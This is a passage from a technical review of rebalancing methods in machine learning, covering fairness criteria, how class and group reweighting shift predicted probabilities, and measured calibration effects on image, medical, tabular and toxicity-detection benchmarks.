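| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and class | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious attribute and class | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

In the X-ray example, balancing by sex does not narrow the gap between the sexes, while balancing by pacemaker and disease halves it. The small losses from the unhelpful groupings are within the variation between runs, although a poor choice of grouping lowered AUC by up to 0.08 in single experiments.

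This happens because each choice produces a different mix of training images. The two sexes were already equal in number, so after resampling by sex the shortcut is still correct for 87.5% of the training images. Resampling by pacemaker and disease lowers this to 50% overall, but the shortcut is still correct for 73% of one sex and 36% of the other. Balancing all three attributes lowers it to 50% for both. Across the datasets, the model did better the closer a grouping could bring the training mix to the test mix, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

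Balancing on the right attribute matters more than having exact labels. Performance declined once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but even with half of them wrong, accuracy for the worse-off group on the second attribute was 74.1%, still above ERM. Alloula and colleagues knew which attribute caused the gap because they had planted it, but in real data the difficulty is finding this out. They advise against balancing when there is no evidence that the available attributes are connected to the bias, which is sensible for images with many possible shortcuts.

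### Should error rates be equal?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue against equality as a goal in itself, using the example of a lung cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Lowering the threshold for Black patients finds more of their cancers but also causes more false alarms, which are less harmful than missed cancers. If a gap remains when lowering the threshold further would cause too many false alarms, the system could close it by missing more cancers in white patients, but that would not help any Black patients.

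They propose minimum rates instead, such as finding at least 80% of the cases in every group. In the table at the start of this section, only the version in which B alone improves would meet that standard. A minimum rate also needs a limit on false alarms because, as Zietlow and colleagues note, a classifier that always answers "yes" finds every case. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by accuracy in the worst group.

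Other rules protect the better-off group directly. Tan and colleagues require that no group have a higher expected error than under ERM. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar compromise that keeps equality as the aim but adds a baseline for each group, so that lowering one group to match another no longer counts as a solution. Taken literally, a no-harm rule would reject Kumar's balanced Waterbirds model, because landbirds on land lost 2.9 points while waterbirds on land gained 28.5. Mittelstadt and colleagues object more narrowly to losses that bring no gain for the worse-off group. The Waterbirds loss differs from those because ignoring the background causes both the loss and the gain.

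The case for parity between groups is stronger when there is a fixed amount to distribute. If a model decides which patients get a limited number of intensive-care beds, giving a bed to one patient means denying it to another. Zong and colleagues suggest aiming for parity in such decisions. In diagnosis, where a correct answer for one patient takes nothing from anyone else, they suggest aiming for the best possible result for the group with the worst results.

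The other argument for parity is that the labels may be wrong. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which may go unrecorded more often among minority women because they are less likely to be screened. Loan records have a similar problem if lenders rejected qualified Black applicants. A model that reproduces such labels also reproduces the discrimination in them, so a loss of measured accuracy may be an improvement.

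How well Kamiran–Calders weights correct this depends on the group sizes. Suppose 10% of each of two groups are ill, and doctors record the correct rate in group A but only 6% in group B. If the groups are equal in size, the overall recorded rate is 8%, and the weights bring both groups to that rate. This corrects half of the error in group B but creates a new error in group A. If group B is a fifth of the population, the overall recorded rate is 9.2%, so both groups end up close to the true 10%.

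The same recorded rates would occur if group B really were healthier, in which case the weights would needlessly cause missed cases in group A. A minimum rate does not solve this problem, because it covers only recorded cases, not the ones doctors missed. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to examine a sample of patients from both groups, including those without a diagnosis.

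## Why rebalancing changes predicted probabilities

The probability that a classifier assigns to "blond" depends on the photograph and on how common blond hair was in training. Rebalancing makes blond hair more common in training than in the original population, so even a perfectly trained network will assign it probabilities that are too high for that population.

### The odds formula

With a weight $w_y$ for each class $y$, the network trains as if its data came from $Q(x,y)\propto w_y\,P(x,y)$ instead of the original distribution $P$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probability for each class equals $Q(y\mid x)$. Dividing the probabilities of the two classes for the same image cancels the constant that makes $Q$ add up to one:

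$$\frac{Q(y=1\mid x)}{Q(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{w_1}{w_0}\cdot\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)}$$

A model that fits the weighted data perfectly is calibrated for the weighted distribution $Q$. Its predicted odds of one class against another are the true odds times the ratio of the two classes' weights.

Suppose a class makes up 15% of the data and the weights balance it fully. The weights then multiply the odds of that class by 0.85/0.15, or 5.67. An image with a true probability of 30% has odds of 0.43, which the weights raise to 2.43, so the model predicts a probability of 71%. The log-odds of every image rise by the same amount, $\ln 5.67=1.73$, so the ranking of the images stays the same. A predicted 50% now corresponds to a true 15%, the prevalence of the class. In theory, balancing the classes and keeping a 50% threshold therefore gives the same decisions as ordinary training with a 15%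 threshold.

*Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) describes rebalancing as training on one population to do well on another. It gives error rates for two classes that differ in one normally distributed feature, with means two standard deviations apart. If the rare class has a prevalence of 15%, the best possible classifier for the original population misses 45% of the rare class and misclassifies 3% of the common class. The best classifier for a balanced population misclassifies 16% of each class, and its accuracy on the original population is 84%, compared with 91% for the first classifier.

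For simple models, the formula closely predicts the shift seen in practice. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regressions to tabular data on 2,695 women with ovarian tumours, 518 of which were malignant. Balancing the classes should raise the log-odds of malignancy by $\ln(2177/518)=1.44$. On test patients, the log-odds were too high by 1.32 to 1.50 after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, which creates new records by interpolating between neighbouring records in the rare class. Without balancing, the error was at most 0.06. In simulations with 1%, 10% and 30% positives, the median shifts were at least 4.5, 2.1 and 0.7, compared with predicted shifts of 4.60, 2.20 and 0.85.

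Balancing did not help the regressions separate malignant from benign tumours either. Without it, they detected about 30% of the malignant tumours at a 50% threshold. Balancing the data and lowering the threshold to 19%, the prevalence of malignancy, each raised this to between 69% and 75%. Studies of resampling rarely evaluate predicted probabilities. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) audited 71 empirical studies and found no calibration measure in any of them.

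### Groups that the network can see

With group weights, the shift depends on the attribute as well as the class. The weights now apply to pairs of class $y$ and attribute $a$, and the odds become

$$\frac{Q(y=1\mid x)}{Q(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{\sum_a w_{1,a}\,P(y=1,a\mid x)}{\sum_a w_{0,a}\,P(y=0,a\mid x)}$$

If the image clearly shows the attribute, only one term remains in each sum, and reweighting multiplies the true odds by $w_{1,a}/w_{0,a}$. For inverse-frequency weights on CelebA, this factor is 3.1 for women (71,629/22,880) and 48 for men (66,874/1,387). Kamiran–Calders weights, which leave the overall share of blond people unchanged, give factors of 0.55 for women and 8.4 for men. The table shows the probabilities a perfectly fitted model would predict.

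| True probability of "blond" | Inverse frequency, woman | Inverse frequency, man | Kamiran–Calders, woman | Kamiran–Calders, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 72% | 3% | 31% |
| 20% | 44% | 92% | 12% | 68% |
| 50% | 76% | 98% | 35% | 89% |

When the true probability of blond hair is 5%, the model with inverse-frequency weights labels the woman "not blond" with 86% confidence and is right 95% of the time, so it is underconfident by 9 points. It labels the man "blond" with 72% confidence and is right 5% of the time, so it is overconfident by 67 points. Most photographs are clearer. For a man whose true probability is 0.1%, the model predicts 4.6% and still labels him "not blond."

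When the attribute is unclear from the image, the factor lies between the two extremes. For example, if a face is equally likely to be a man's or a woman's, with a 5% chance of blond hair in either case, inverse-frequency weights raise the predicted probability of blond hair to 58%.

A 50% threshold on the reweighted model corresponds to a true probability of being blond of 24% for women and 2% for men, which are the shares of each sex that are blond. Group balancing thus amounts to using a separate threshold for each sex, provided the network can tell women from men.

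Whether the shift is an error depends on the data the model is used on. On either background, the Waterbirds test set has 3.5 landbirds for every waterbird, so a perfectly fitted group-balanced model overstates the odds of "waterbird" by a factor of 3.5. An ERM model that reproduces the training proportions overstates those odds by a factor of 20 on water backgrounds and understates them by a factor of 18 on land backgrounds. Rebalancing should therefore improve calibration on Waterbirds and worsen it on CelebA, whose test set is as skewed as its training set.

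Group DRO's shift is harder to predict, because its weights depend on the losses during training.

### Undoing the shift

To recover the true probability, one divides the model's odds by the same factor. With a stated probability $q$, training prevalence $\pi_Q$ (after weighting) and real prevalence $\pi_P$,

$$p=\frac{q\,r}{q\,r+(1-q)\,s},\qquad r=\frac{\pi_P}{\pi_Q},\quad s=\frac{1-\pi_P}{1-\pi_Q}$$

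In the example with 15% prevalence, $r=0.3$ and $s=1.7$, which turns 71% back into 30%.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, extend the correction to groups. Their network predicts the class and the attribute together. They multiply each group's probability by its real share divided by its training share, rescale the results to add up to one, and sum over the attribute:

$$P(y\mid x)\propto\sum_a Q(y,a\mid x)\,\frac{P(y,a)}{Q(y,a)}$$

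The balanced model gives the man a 72% probability of being blond and a 28% probability of not being blond. In the real data, blond men make up 0.85% of images and non-blond men 41.1%. Correcting for these shares lowers the probability that he is blond to 5%.

The correction depends on three assumptions. The first is that images within each group look the same in use as in training, which is false if the waterbirds belong to new species or the photographs come from a different camera. Synthetic images can also break this assumption. Xia and Klusowski show that the harm from synthetic examples depends on how far they differ from real ones. For SMOTE, the bound on this harm includes a term of $N_1^{-1/d}$, where $N_1$ is the number of rare examples and $d$ the number of features. With 1,387 examples and 20 features, this term is 0.70, and doubling the examples lowers it only to 0.67.

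The real group shares must also be known, and Sun and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled images from where the model is used. They start with the training shares, compute each image's group probabilities, average these to get new shares, and repeat. On coloured digits and chest X-rays, the adapted models beat models that ignore the attribute when the correlation in the new data was strong in either direction. With the right shares, a model can use a spurious attribute as evidence when an image is ambiguous.

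Finally, the model's outputs must match the weighted distribution. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, applied the formula to boosted trees trained on tabular data after SMOTE. The correction raised mean ECE from 9.0 to 9.6 points, whereas isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed frequencies on held-out data, lowered it from 9.0 to 2.6. Liu attributes the increase to SMOTE changing what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. But the boosted trees' ECE was already 8.2 points without resampling, so SMOTE had probably shifted the probabilities much less than the formula corrects for. Subtracting a shift that is mostly absent adds error. On one dataset, the correction raised ECE from 3.5 to 8.2 points.

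Class weights also had little effect on ECE in Liu's experiments. Averaged over boosted trees and random forests, ECE was 5.2 points without weights and 5.8 with them, while undersampling raised it to 18.6. Liu infers that the harm comes from altering the data rather than the loss. But under the odds formula, weighting and undersampling have the same target, so it is more likely that the trees fitted their training records closely enough for the weights to lose most of their effect.

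On the most skewed dataset, with 1.4% positives, undersampling raised ECE from 0.8 to 39.5 points. Liu attributes this to training on only about 50 records, since a balanced random subsample of that size gave equally poor calibration. That control is itself a form of undersampling, so it can't separate the effect of the small sample from that of the changed class balance. The change in balance alone could produce an error this large, because a model that had learned nothing from balanced data except the class proportions would predict 50% for every record, 48.6 points above the actual rate.

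Correcting the probabilities but keeping a 50% threshold also undoes the changes in the model's decisions. The man at 72% returns to 5%, and the model calls him "not blond" again. Keeping the new decisions requires lowering the threshold by the same factor. For a model that estimates $P(y\mid x)$ perfectly, balanced training is pointless because ERM with lower thresholds gives the same result. Sun and colleagues defend balanced training for imperfect networks, because ordinary training can teach a network the shortcut instead of robust features, and adjusting its probabilities later cannot supply the missing features. They therefore train towards balanced groups and then convert the probabilities back.

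### Overconfidence from memorised images

Networks can also misstate probabilities because they overfit their training images, a problem unrelated to class proportions. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained a vision transformer on 10,000 small images of cars and trucks. Early in training, the model misclassified more than 20% of new images, but its ECE on them was under 5 points. Later it fitted the training images almost perfectly, with confidence near 100%. It was just as confident on new images, so its ECE on them rose close to its error rate. When a network instead received new images on every pass, its ECE stayed at or below about 5 points.

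Across the network designs they tested, calibration on the training images was nearly perfect, and the gap in ECE between training and test images was no larger than the gap in error. They did not test reweighting or oversampling, but the same mechanism should affect minority groups most. Oversampling repeats the same images of blond men dozens of times per pass, and a large weight has a similar effect. The wide reweighted networks of Sagawa and colleagues misclassified more than 60% of the blond men in CelebA's test set. If the networks' confidence was near 100%, they were overconfident by about 60 percentage points on that group.

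Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, explain why memorising hurts a small class more. They analyse a linear classifier with enough features to separate its training data perfectly. On new data, each class's scores follow a bell curve that lies partly on the wrong side of the boundary. On the training data, the classifier pushes every score in the lower part of that curve up to the edge of the margin. In their simulation, where the small class made up 15% of the data, it pushed up the scores of more than half of that class. They found the same pattern in features that a ResNet-18 had extracted from photographs of dogs and deer. Training scores are therefore a poor guide for correcting the probabilities of a network that fits its data perfectly.

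Memorising also weakens the shift, because weights lose their effect once a network fits every training image. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated Byrd and Lipton's CIFAR-10 experiment and again found that the effect of class weights disappeared with long training, unless a penalty on large parameters kept the scores small. A strongly penalised or briefly trained network should therefore show mostly the shift, while a network trained to fit every image should show mostly overconfidence.

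The two errors can push the predicted probability for the same photograph in opposite directions. The shift makes the probability of "blond" too high for men, but a network that has memorised the blond men in its training set and still relies on the shortcut will confidently classify a new blond man as "not blond".

### Telling the two apart

The shift adds the same constant to all log-odds, while overconfidence moves them further from zero. The table shows both effects for the class with 15% prevalence, assuming that overconfidence doubles the log-odds.

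| True probability | Shift only | Overconfidence only | Shift, then overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.3% | 8% |
| 30% | 71% | 16% | 86% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 98% | 99% | over 99.9% |

To measure them, van den Goorbergh and colleagues fit a logistic regression on held-out data, with $\hat{p}$ the model's stated probability:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}}$$

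With the slope $\beta$ fixed at 1, the intercept $\alpha$ measures the shift, and a negative value means the probabilities are too high. A second fit also estimates $\beta$, and a value below 1 indicates overconfidence. At 15% prevalence, class balancing alone should give $\alpha=-1.73$ and a slope of 1. In the tumour data, the slope was 0.99 without balancing and 0.85 after undersampling, which left fewer patients to learn from. In the simulations, re-estimating only the intercept removed the shift in nearly every case, but this correction cannot change the slope.

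Group weights require a separate regression for each value of the attribute. On CelebA, inverse-frequency weights should give an intercept of about −1.1 for women and −3.9 for men. Pooling the sexes would mix these two shifts, which could distort the slope even if the network is not overconfident.

Another check is to compute the calibration error on held-out images weighted as in training. This weighting recreates the distribution for which the model should be calibrated, so it removes the shift caused by rebalancing, and any remaining error has another cause, usually overconfidence. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but not the shift, because a predicted 50% remains 50% at any temperature, even though the true probability may be 15%. Sun and colleagues therefore fit a temperature and a separate constant for each group.

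### Calibration against equal error rates

Even a model with neither problem cannot meet every fairness criterion an audit might use. The debate over these criteria began with COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

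Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a model can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same prevalence. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for the positives of both groups, and the same average score for the negatives. Even meeting all three approximately requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence.

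Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short geometric proof. Let $c_{fp}$ be the average probability that the model gives to negatives, $c_{fn}$ the average amount by which its probability for positives falls short of 100%, and $\mu$ the prevalence in the group. Among images with a stated probability $h$, a calibrated model has a share $h$ of positives. The probability it gives to negatives therefore averages $h(1-h)$ per image, and so does the shortfall on positives. Over the whole group,

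$$(1-\mu)\,c_{fp}=\mu\,c_{fn}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c_{fn}=\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\,c_{fp}$$

On a graph of the two error rates, all calibrated models for a group lie on a line through the origin with slope $(1-\mu)/\mu$. Groups with different prevalence have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where there are no errors. For CelebA the slopes are 3.1 for women and 48 for men, the same factors by which inverse-frequency weights multiply the odds. Those weights make the prevalence 50% for both sexes, so both lines have a slope of 1 on the weighted distribution. This removes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but the conflict returns when the probabilities are converted back to the original population.

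A calibrated model can still equalise one of the two error rates. Suppose $c_{fn}$ is 16% for women and 40% for men, and no better model for men is available. Pleiss and colleagues show that the best solution is to withhold information from the better-off group. For about 40% of the women, chosen at random, the model would replace the individual prediction with 24%, the prevalence among women. This is levelling down, because it raises $c_{fn}$ for women to 40% without lowering it for men.

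Yes-or-no decisions face a similar conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that links the false-positive rate (FPR) to prevalence $p$, precision (PPV) and the share of positives missed (FNR):

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the false-positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. CelebA's prevalences are much further apart. If a model has 80% precision and finds 80% of blond people in both sexes, the false-positive rate is

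$$\text{women: }\frac{0.242}{0.758}\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.8}\cdot0.8=6.4\%,\qquad \text{men: }\frac{0.0203}{0.9797}\cdot\frac{0.2}{0.8}\cdot0.8=0.4\%$$

The model wrongly labels women blond 15 times as often as men, although a "blond" label is equally reliable for both. Chouldechova points out that calibrated probabilities do not guarantee equal precision across groups at a given threshold, because the scores above it may be distributed differently.

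*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids part of the conflict by treating probabilities and decisions as separate outputs. The probabilities must be calibrated, and only the decisions need equal error rates. One way to do this is to set a different decision threshold for each group. In an example with prevalences of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lowers the second group's threshold to 0.30, the group's prevalence. This raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's, and lowers its miss rate to 26.6%.

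Inverse-frequency weights implicitly set such thresholds on CelebA, at 24% for women and 2% for men. Reporting corrected probabilities alongside those decisions keeps the probabilities calibrated, but Chouldechova's identity still applies to the decisions. If the model finds 80% of blond people in both sexes and has a false-positive rate of 6.4% for both, a "blond" label is correct for 80% of the women who receive it and 21% of the men.

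## Measured calibration after mitigation, and attempts to restore it

The odds formula predicts that rebalancing will improve calibration on Waterbirds and worsen it on CelebA, and Yang and colleagues' results fit both predictions. The table gives ECE in percentage points for the nine image datasets in their benchmark, with group labels known.

| Dataset | Share of rarer class | ERM | Reweighting | Oversampling | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
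|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 43% | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 40% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Waterbirds | 23% | 12.9 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 7.1 |
| CelebA | 15% | 3.3 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| CheXpert | 10% | 8.6 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 21.1 | 39.5 |
| CXRMultisite | 2% | 0.3 | 37.2 | 4.1 | 29.3 | 41.5 |
| NICO++ | 60 similar classes | 10.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 19.4 |
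| ImageNetBG | 9 equal classes | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| Living17 | 17 equal classes | 53.5 | 53.5 | 47.5 | 55.8 | 3.4 |

All four corrections lower ECE on Waterbirds and raise it on CelebA, by about 4 to 6 points in each case. The increases on CelebA are much larger than the variation between runs. Group DRO's improvement of 3.8 points on Waterbirds is less certain, because ERM varied by 1.7 points between runs and Group DRO by 2.2.

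### Why the two datasets move in opposite directions

The make-up of the test sets probably explains this. Half of the Waterbirds test images have a misleading background, whereas CelebA's test set is as skewed as its training set. This explanation is an inference, but other figures from the benchmark support it.

The first row of this table is the share of images each model assigns to the rarer class, "waterbird" or "blond", minus that class's true share. The assigned share comes from the counts of correct answers and false alarms derived earlier from the published accuracies.

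| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, reweighting | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of rarer-class labels | 7.5 points | 3.2 points | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |
| Error rate | 15.9% | 8.2% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| ECE | 12.9 points | 7.0 points | 3.3 points | 7.9 points |

On Waterbirds, reweighting reduces the number of images wrongly labeled as waterbirds, and ECE falls. On the other dataset, it increases the number of people wrongly labeled as blond, and ECE rises. ECE also stays close to the error rate, which it would equal if the network gave every answer 100% confidence. On Waterbirds, it is more than 80% of the error rate both before and after reweighting. The reweighted network therefore seems better calibrated there mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, not because it is less confident.

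Runs without group labels for the training images, where the weights could balance only the classes, also support this. On CelebA, class weights gave an ECE of 7.8 points, almost the same as group weights, although worst-group accuracy was 81.5% with class weights and 89.7% with group weights. The harm to calibration on CelebA therefore seems to come from making blond people half of the training data, regardless of which blond people they are. On Waterbirds, class weights left the link between bird and background in place, and ECE fell only to 10.6 points.

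Reweighting also harms calibration more as the rarer class becomes rarer. It changed ECE by −2.1 points on MetaShift, +0.8 on MIMIC-CXR, +4.6 on CelebA, +12.3 on CheXpert and +36.9 on CXRMultisite. Text datasets show the same pattern. ECE did not change on MultiNLI, whose three classes are equal in size, but rose from 2.1 to 14.1 on clinical notes where 10% of patients died. Waterbirds is the exception, which would make sense if removing the shortcut affects calibration more than the shift towards the rarer class does.

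Oversampling hardly changed the model's behaviour on CXRMultisite, so its ECE of only 4.1 is not really another exception. Worst-group accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 19.4% for reweighting. The smallest group has 574 of the 338,134 images, so the sampler repeats them hundreds of times, and the network has probably memorised them.

Last-layer retraining has the highest ECE on most of these datasets, apparently for a different reason. On CheXpert it classifies 78.2% of images correctly and has an ECE of 39.5. With two classes, confidence in the chosen class cannot fall below 50%, so underconfidence of 39.5 points is impossible at that accuracy. The benchmark most likely compared the predicted probability of one fixed class with that class's frequency. Because the rarer class makes up 10% of the data, a model that gave every patient a probability of about 50% would then be off by 40 points.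 The strong weight penalty in last-layer retraining can produce such low-confidence predictions without changing how patients are ranked. On Living17, where every method gets about 70% of the images wrong, the same low confidence gives by far the best ECE in the table, 3.4 points.

### Does calibration trade off against worst-group accuracy?

Yang and colleagues report that expected calibration error (ECE) has a "clear *negative* correlation" with worst-group accuracy and call this a fundamental trade-off. But lower ECE means better calibration, so a negative correlation would mean that calibration and worst-group accuracy improve together, which contradicts the claim of a trade-off.

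The published tables show both patterns, so they do not support a general rule in either direction. Across the 19 methods on Waterbirds, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and ECE is −0.67, so the methods that help the worst group also tend to be better calibrated. On CelebA the correlation is −0.08, but it becomes +0.82 without Learning from Failure and LDAM, which both have an ECE of about 28 points. Among the remaining methods, those that help the worst group tend to be worse calibrated. LDAM, a loss that requires larger margins for rare classes, has a high ECE on nearly every dataset. The paper bases its claim on plots of many individual models, whereas the tables contain only the best settings for each method, so the two need not agree exactly.

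ECE is nevertheless a poor criterion for choosing a model. The study compared 14 criteria for deciding when to stop training without group labels against the stopping point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Stopping at the lowest validation ECE gave worst-group accuracy that was 17.9 points below this best result on average, the largest gap for any criterion. The gap was 20.5 points on CelebA and 11.0 on Waterbirds, where good calibration and good worst-group accuracy otherwise go together. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left an average gap of only 2.4 points. One plausible reason for ECE's poor performance is that networks are often well calibrated early in training, when they are still inaccurate and not yet overconfident.

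### Uncertainty on medical images

A doctor may care less about whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time than about whether the model is uncertain when it is wrong. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) tested the usefulness of uncertainty estimates on three tasks in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*. They compared ordinary training, training on a set cut down until two patient groups were equal in size, and Group DRO. They discarded the most uncertain predictions and evaluated the rest, but did not measure ECE. If the uncertainty estimates are useful, accuracy should rise and the gap between the groups should shrink as more predictions are discarded.

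The first task was to sort photographs of skin lesions into eight classes, with patients aged 60 or over in one group and younger patients in the other. For each image, three networks made 20 predictions each, with random parts of the network switched off every time. The uncertainty was the entropy of the combined predictions, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes. The test set had 1,985 images per group, with the same mix of diseases in both. These are the results before discarding anything:

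| Training | Accuracy, 60 and over | Accuracy, under 60 | Gap | Mean accuracy over classes, 60 and over | Mean accuracy over classes, under 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.7% | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 72.6% | 66.8% |
| Balanced | 77.3% | 76.7% | 0.6 points | 63.7% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 79.6% | 78.4% | 1.2 points | 72.0% | 71.3% |

With ordinary training, discarding uncertain predictions raised accuracy in both groups and narrowed the gap between them. The network made more mistakes in one group but was also less certain there. With balanced training, discarding uncertain predictions raised accuracy but widened the gap, so more of the remaining confident mistakes were in one group. With group DRO, the gap narrowed for common diseases but grew slightly for overall accuracy and some rare diseases.

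Mehta and colleagues conclude that making predictions fairer can make uncertainty estimates poorer. For balancing, a simpler explanation is the loss of data. Balancing cut the training set from 18,850 images to 8,332. Images of squamous cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, fell from 522 to 104, and the share of these cases the network recognised fell from 83% to 17% in older patients and from 54% to 21% in younger ones. Each percentage comes from only 24 test images, but the drops are too large to be chance.

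The improvement in fairness is less certain. A gap between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so neither the original gap of 1.9 points nor its reduction to 0.6 is clearly different from zero. When the researchers divided the patients by sex instead of age, ordinary training produced no accuracy gap.

Their other tasks did not involve classifying whole images, but they help to distinguish the two methods. In outlining brain tumours, balancing left 60 of the 198 training scans. The overlap between predicted and true outlines, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 90.3 to 82.3 for large tumours and from 87.0 to 83.5 for small ones. The gap narrowed because overlap fell more for large tumours, then widened again as the researchers discarded uncertain parts of the images. In predicting Alzheimer's test scores from brain scans, the balanced model's gap also grew as uncertain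 predictions were discarded, whereas Group DRO had the smallest errors and its gap shrank. The results are therefore stronger evidence against discarding training data than against correcting for groups in general.

### Results on tabular data and text

The largest recent comparison, *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), uses patient records from ten clinical prediction tasks with 605,842 patients. The researchers asked the original developers of several models to retrain them, changing only the class balance. Undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, which interpolates new records, made the classes equal in each training set. The test data kept their real proportions, with the event making up 2% to 35% of cases.

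No method improved the models' ability to rank patients. AUC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.010 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. For scale, predicting 4% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.038 if 4% of patients have the event. The intercept and slope of the calibration regression also moved well away from their ideal values, so the predicted probabilities were shifted overall and had the wrong spread.

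Some kinds of resampling did less harm to the calibration of tree ensembles. Across the five tabular datasets that Liu tested, SMOTE raised mean ECE from 5.2 to 6.1 points and oversampling raised it to 6.4, far smaller increases than undersampling caused. SMOTE also slightly improved the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of rare cases found, from 0.530 to 0.546, so F1 alone would not have revealed the worse calibration.

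In text, the differences between groups are clearer. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a language model to detect toxicity in online comments, 8% of which were toxic. Such classifiers tend to treat any mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity. Surana compared ERM with reweighting and Group DRO, using groups defined by the identity mentioned and the label. Overall ECE was 1.3 points for ERM, 4.2 for reweighting and 13.4 for Group DRO. The table gives ECE by comment subject.

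| Identity mentioned | Test comments | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18,217 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 11.8 |
| white | 276 | 8.7 | 25.7 | 13.5 |
| black | 146 | 9.5 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Muslim | 247 | 7.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| female | 566 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 12.5 |

ERM is well calibrated on average because 91% of the comments mention no identity. Reweighting leaves those comments almost as well calibrated but roughly triples the calibration error on comments that mention white or black people. Group DRO has about the same calibration error on every group, so it closes the gap by raising the error on the comments that were better calibrated. It would rank best if the methods were compared only on the difference between groups.

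Part of ERM's gap may come from small samples, since chance raises ECE far more in a group of 146 comments than in one of 18,217. Surana's confidence intervals do not remove this effect, because resampling a small group adds more of the same chance error. Small samples cannot explain an ECE above 25 points, however. Group DRO's overall ECE is too high to be consistent with its group ECEs if all of them use the same bins, so Surana probably computed them differently.

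Reweighting gave most harmless comments that mention white people a lower probability of toxicity than ERM did, and the average probability fell from 21% to 13%. But the share with a probability above 90% rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, or from about one comment to 19. A site that automatically deleted comments above 90% would therefore delete more of these harmless comments after reweighting.

Like Mehta and colleagues, Surana discarded uncertain predictions. Keeping the most confident 70% lowered ERM's error rate from 5.4% to 0.8%, but Group DRO's error rate rose as more predictions were discarded. A shift in the odds can produce this rise. If full balancing multiplies the odds of toxicity by 11.5, the ratio of harmless to toxic comments, then a comment with a 4% true probability of being toxic gets a prediction of 32%. The model classifies it as harmless with 68% confidence and is right 96% of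 the time. A comment with a true probability of 40% gets a prediction of 88%, so the model classifies it as toxic with 88% confidence and is right 40% of the time. Discarding the less confident prediction therefore removes the more accurate one. If this is the cause, converting the probabilities back before discarding would help, but the experiment did not include that step.

Even under ERM, discarding low-confidence predictions did little to reduce the error rate on comments that mention white people. At least 14% of the remaining predictions were wrong at every discard level and with every method, because many of the wrong predictions had high confidence.

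### Temperature scaling and recalibration

Prior correction, which converts the predicted odds back to match the original class proportions, is the easiest fix to apply because it requires no fitting. But it can add error, as it did for the boosted trees that Liu tested. None of the image benchmark results include this correction, so they do not show how much of the rise in calibration error on CelebA it would remove.

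The other standard repairs fit a curve to held-out data. Let $z$ be the log-odds that a model gives to the positive class, and $\sigma$ the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are then

$$p_{\text{temp}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T}\right),\qquad p_{\text{Platt}}=\sigma(az+b)$$

Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but not the shift. Platt scaling can correct both because it also includes the offset $b$. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing function, but it needs more data.

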